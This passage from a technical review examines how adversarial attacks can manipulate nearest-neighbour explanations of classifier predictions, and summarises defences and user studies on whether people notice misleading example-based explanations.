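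Using the vote did little harm to accuracy. Su and colleagues tested it with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In all six cases, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original network's.

The explanation is faithful to the wrapper, which can disagree with the original network. It is complete only if the tool shows every record that voted. If 30 of 50 voting records are labelled "toxic", but three of the nearest five are labelled "benign", showing only those five would seem to contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues instead suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority agrees with the prediction. This makes the explanation more plausible, but it hides some of the evidence.

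They also looked for sets of training records whose removal would change a prediction. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper, they found such a set for every test input. The median set size was 211 records for toxic statements and 77.5 for the sentence task. A handful of displayed examples is therefore probably only a small part of the support for a typical prediction.

In the removal test, Su and colleagues left the encoder unchanged, although it had learned from all the training records, including the ones they removed. The examples explain the final vote but not why the encoder placed the input near them.

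NN-kNN goes further by training the encoder and the neighbour comparison together. Ye, Leake and colleagues, in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, present a 2025 revision of the model. For each input, it does the following:

1. Draw a sample of stored training cases from every class.
2. Compute the representations of the input and the cases.
3. Add up the differences between their features, using learned weights, to get a distance to each case.
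4. Turn each distance into an activation between 0 and 1. Nearby cases have high activations and distant ones have activations close to 0.
5. Multiply each activation by the case's learned weight, add the results for each class, and predict the class with the highest total.

At the start of training, every case has the same range B. A case identical to the input has an activation of about 0.98, a case at distance B/2 has 0.5, and a case at distance B has 0.02. An input far from every case therefore activates none of them strongly. Showing these low activations would warn the user that the examples are a poor match.

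The revised model labelled 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network with the same encoder. On images of house numbers, the figures were 86.7% and 87.5%. These were small networks, so the results don't show whether NN-kNN can match much more accurate models.

Sampling can also make explanations less stable. In these tests, the model compared each input with 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If the tool draws a new sample each time, it could show different examples for the same photograph even without an attack. Fixing the sample would prevent this, but the tool would then never show most of the training images.

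Neither design protects the encoder. An attacker who moves the representation close to cases from the wrong class changes the examples and the prediction together, so the explanation remains faithful to the wrong answer. The AlexNet classifier described earlier, which also predicted from its closest stored example, failed this way. Su et al. and Ye et al. evaluated their models on unaltered data, so their results don't measure this weakness.

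The displayed examples can also change while the prediction stays the same. Ye and colleagues describe correct predictions in which many weaker activations outweigh the most strongly activated cases, which belong to another class. The attack on PrototypeDL described earlier exploited the same property.

### Training the neighbours to resist attack

A developer can train the encoder specifically to protect its neighbours. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, begin with a stronger attack. For each class c, they find the K training records closest to the input at a chosen layer and calculate a similarity score S_c, which is higher when those records are closer. For an input whose true class is y, the loss is

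−log(S_y / Σ S_c)

where the sum covers all the classes. The loss rises as the input moves away from its own class and towards the others. Unlike a vote, it gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

The attack was tested on a VGG16 network already trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The label came from a vote among the five nearest neighbours at one or two groups of layers. The defence adds the same loss to adversarial training, so the network learns to keep altered images close to training records of their own class. The table shows accuracy under attack.

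| Layers searched | Older attack, ordinary adversarial training | New attack, ordinary adversarial training | New attack, new defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third group | 60.7% | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Fourth group | 50.8% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Both | 54.9% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

The explanations were much less robust under the new attack than under the older one. The defence recovered 5 to 8 percentage points, but the neighbours still voted for the wrong class in more than half the cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that the defence caused no appreciable loss of accuracy on unaltered images and needed about as much training compute as ordinary adversarial training.

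Keeping the searched layer secret gave little protection. An attack on both groups reduced accuracy at the fourth group to 37.1%, almost as low as under an attack on that group alone.

In one example, the attack on a photograph of a truck changed the class of four of its five nearest neighbours before the defence and one afterwards.

Before the attack, all 50 nearest neighbours had the correct label for 86.89% of the images that resisted it, compared with 22.91% of the images on which it succeeded. A developer could check for this agreement to identify inputs whose examples are likely to be fragile. The check is less useful for an image that someone may already have altered, because an attack can also produce neighbours that all agree.

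### Using a larger learning rate

A remedy that needs less computation can stabilise some heat maps, but Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) didn't test it on explanations that use training examples. Their paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that ordinary training is enough if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is large enough. They measured how far an attack could turn a heat map away from its original direction, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a ResNet-50 network, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Adding an explicit penalty for unstable heat maps gave similar results but took about four times as long to train.

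The benefit often didn't extend to heat maps based on attention weights, which show how strongly a transformer network connects different parts of its input. There is also reason to doubt that it would extend to neighbours. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from one input to the next. But representation neighbours depend on how far the representation moves, and it can move a long way without any curvature. In the earlier example of a representation that adds up 100 features, the gradient is the same at every input, so a heat map based on it would never change, even though adding 0.1 to every feature was enough to replace the nearest record.

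## Do people notice when the examples mislead?

People often notice misleading examples if they know what the input shows, but otherwise they often miss them. In one study of attacked photographs, users who saw the nearest training images rejected the model's wrong label about 75% of the time on a broad mix of objects and animals, but only about 58% of the time on dog breeds. Most of the other evidence concerns errors on unaltered inputs.

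### Attacked photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 people online. About half judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 photographs, along with the label a ResNet-34 network chose for each and the network's confidence, and decided whether each label was right.

Of the five groups, one saw no explanation, three saw a heat map, and one saw the three nearest training images, measured by Euclidean distance at the last convolutional layer. The photographs came from a pool with equal numbers of correct labels, ordinary errors and adversarial errors. The attack used an L∞ budget of 16/255, because weaker attacks mostly stopped working once the researchers saved the images as JPEG files. Participants didn't know that some photographs were adversarial.

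The table gives each group's average accuracy over all the photographs.

| What users saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heat map of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Nearest-neighbour explanations gave the best result on ImageNet but nearly the worst on dogs, where users did significantly worse with them than with no explanation. Breaking the results down by type of photograph shows why.

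| | ImageNet, no explanation | ImageNet, neighbours | Dogs, no explanation | Dogs, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 85.62% | 89.28% | 75.14% | 79.56% |
| Ordinary errors rejected | 60.80% | 63.33% | 41.71% | 33.01% |
| Adversarial errors rejected | about 71% | 75.07% | about 68% | about 58% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from each group's overall average, assuming that a third of the photographs were adversarial. The same calculation for ImageNet with neighbours gives 75.06%, almost exactly the published figure.

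On ImageNet, the neighbours helped users judge all three types of photograph. In one adversarial case, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked. For dogs, the neighbours made users more likely to accept a label whether it was right or wrong. When the network labelled a collie as a Shetland sheepdog, the neighbours looked almost identical to the collie.

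Accepting labels more readily can still improve users' decisions when the model is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that on ordinary dog photographs, in their natural proportions, users shown neighbours would decide correctly 82.88% of the time, compared with 81.14% for a rule that accepted every confident label. A successful attack removes this advantage, because every label it produces is wrong.

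Users caught adversarial errors more often than ordinary ones in all four columns. Ordinary errors tend to occur on difficult photographs, some with debatable official labels, whereas an attacker can start from a clear photograph. Studies of ordinary errors may therefore underestimate how often people would catch errors caused by an attack on a clear photograph of something familiar.

The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw neighbours rejected 47 of 64 adversarial labels, or 73%, which is no better than the public's rate on ImageNet. This small sample provides no evidence that knowing how the explanation works helps people catch these errors.

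Before every question, all the groups saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The study can therefore show what the nearest examples add when people have already seen typical ones, but it cannot show how much examples help compared with seeing none.

The neighbours also came only from the predicted class, so they always matched the label, and the tool would have passed the identical class test automatically. Users could never have seen pandas under the label "gibbon", though a search for raw neighbours might have shown them. Seeing such a mismatch might have led users to reject more of the adversarial labels, but the study didn't test this.

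### Ordinary errors

Neighbours can make a model's ordinary mistakes look more reasonable. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) asked people to judge a network's labels for handwritten digits, with or without neighbours from a twin system. According to *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), people who saw neighbours rated the network's mistakes as less incorrect, although they still recognised them as mistakes. The neighbours did not have this effect on ratings of correct labels.

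*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports two experiments with 349 people, found the same effect. It also found that people trusted the classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%. This loss of trust presumably depends on noticing the errors, so an attack that users miss may not make them much more cautious.

The choice of examples can make a large difference. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 60 people photographs of birds, each with a predicted species and five training images. For 33 of the people, all five images came from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one image from each of the five species the model ranked most likely.

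| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |

Showing people five species instead of one more than doubled the share of errors they caught, but it also made them reject more correct labels. Half the labels in the experiment were wrong, whereas the model is right on 88.59% of ordinary test images. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, they would make the right decision about 83% of the time with one species and 76% with five. Showing five would therefore help only where errors are common, as they would be under attack. An attacker might also be able to push the true species out of the top five, so the user would never see it.

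Another option is to mark the parts of each training image that match the input. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) did this with five pairs of matching patches per neighbour. In tests with about 700 people, users rejected wrong labels more accurately with the marked images than with plain neighbours.

Some studies ask people to predict the model's output instead of judging it. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) showed 160 people unaltered photographs that a network confidently mislabels. They gave two possible labels for each photograph and asked which one the network would choose. Some participants also saw four training images, two for each label, selected to teach them the network's answer rather than as nearest neighbours.

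According to the study's statistical model, a typical participant would foresee 26% of these mistakes with no explanation, 35% with examples and 49% with heat maps. But when the network was right, examples reduced the share of participants' predictions that were correct from 97% to 88%. Folke and colleagues describe the benefit of heat maps as about four times that of examples, but their coefficients imply a little over twice.

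The examples may also influence a person's own view of the input. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, showed people an image's neighbours in a classifier's lower-layer representations. This helped them predict whether the classifier would label the image correctly, but there were also signs that it influenced how they classified the image themselves. If so, an attacker who controls the examples could weaken the judgement people are supposed to use to detect the attack.

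### What a person can check

Vadillo and colleagues analyse what an attacker must do to fool a person as well as a model. This depends on what the person can see. Their analysis contains no user study, but it helps to explain the results above.

A person who sees only the input can't notice that the predicted label is wrong. If they also see the label, the attack can succeed only if they have no time to intervene, can't correct the output, or are unsure what the input shows, as in the difficult diagnoses mentioned earlier. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign, for example, may leave its driver no time to react.

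If the person sees the examples too, the result depends on how the photograph, the label and the examples fit together. For an altered photograph of a panda, the main possibilities are:

| Label | Examples | What someone who knows pandas could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbon | Gibbons | The photograph matches neither the label nor the examples |
| Gibbon | Pandas | The examples match the photograph but not the label |
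| Gibbon | Trucks | Nothing matches |
| Panda | Gibbons | The label is right but the examples are wrong |
| Panda | Different pandas | Nothing wrong |

Vadillo and colleagues consider the first case the most direct extension of an ordinary attack, because the examples support the model's mistake. In the second, the attacker could look for examples that fit both the true class and the wrong label, such as photographs that contain both animals. The researchers expect the third case to be the hardest to carry out unnoticed.

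In the last case, the attack swaps the displayed examples for others of the same class, so even a careful user has no reason to object. None of the user studies described here tested this attack or the fourth case, in which the label stays correct but the examples change to another class.

People can spot a contradiction between an image and its examples only if they have the right knowledge. Some can recognise a broad category but not the types within it, and Vadillo and colleagues argue that an attacker only has to get the broad category right to fool them. A person who can tell dogs from cats, but not collies from Shetland sheepdogs, will see nothing wrong with a collie beside three Shetland sheepdogs. The results on attacked dog photographs fit this prediction. Vadillo and colleagues also argue that only ambiguity is likely to fool an expert.

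### Records that no one can judge by eye

A credit record has no feature that reveals the correct prediction at a glance, as the panda's face does in a photo. Suppose a loan applicant raises their stated income from £31,000 to £31,400, and this changes the model's prediction from "will default" to "will repay". The loan officer sees the new prediction beside three past borrowers who repaid. The altered income looks as ordinary as the true one, and nothing in the record shows whether this applicant will repay.

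The officer can compare the records column by column, which is easier than comparing pixels, but may not know which differences matter. If the applicant is 27 and one of the borrowers was 61, the attack may have moved the representation towards an unsuitable record, or the model may have learned to ignore age, as the pneumonia network in the earlier example ignored distance from the hospital. The safest check is to compare the stated income with a payslip, which doesn't rely on the explanation.

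Misleading examples can also do harm when the prediction is right. Vadillo and colleagues describe a model that correctly rejects a loan request but gives a misleading reason, so the applicant can't fix the real problem. If the explanation consisted of neighbours, the applicant might see several rejected borrowers who had all recently changed jobs, and wait a year before reapplying, when the real obstacle was debt.

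Medical scans fall between photographs and tables. A patient may see a dark spot on a skin image without knowing whether it is cancerous. According to Vadillo and colleagues, an explanation for someone with this level of knowledge has to agree with the features they can see or with the predicted label. Training images with similar dark spots and the wrong diagnosis would satisfy both conditions.

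The closest measurement used non-adversarial errors on unfamiliar writing. Ford and Keane showed 96 English speakers a network's labels for familiar digits and for digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each label came with the three nearest training images, and participants had seen a reference image of every digit beforehand.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
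| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels (5 = strongly agree) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time spent on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Participants missed more than half the errors in the unfamiliar script and spent no longer looking at them. They also reported about the same trust in the system for both scripts. Everyone saw neighbours, so the study can't show whether the neighbours made the errors harder to spot or merely failed to help. A Kannada digit at least has a shape that a person can compare with the examples, unlike a row of financial data.

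A recent study of written explanations also suggests that people need knowledge of their own to notice when an explanation misleads. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people answers to exam-style questions, with explanations written by a language model. Some answers were right, and others were wrong but had explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

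| Basis for trust | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and they cited the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate attempts to mislead, but with written arguments instead of training examples, so the result may not apply to nearest-neighbour explanations.

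Nearest-neighbour examples can still be useful for tabular data when nobody has tampered with it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts worked with a model's predictions on census records and short biographies. Examples were the only type of explanation that improved the participants' overall performance. Users therefore have a good reason to rely on examples, which gives attackers a reason to target them.
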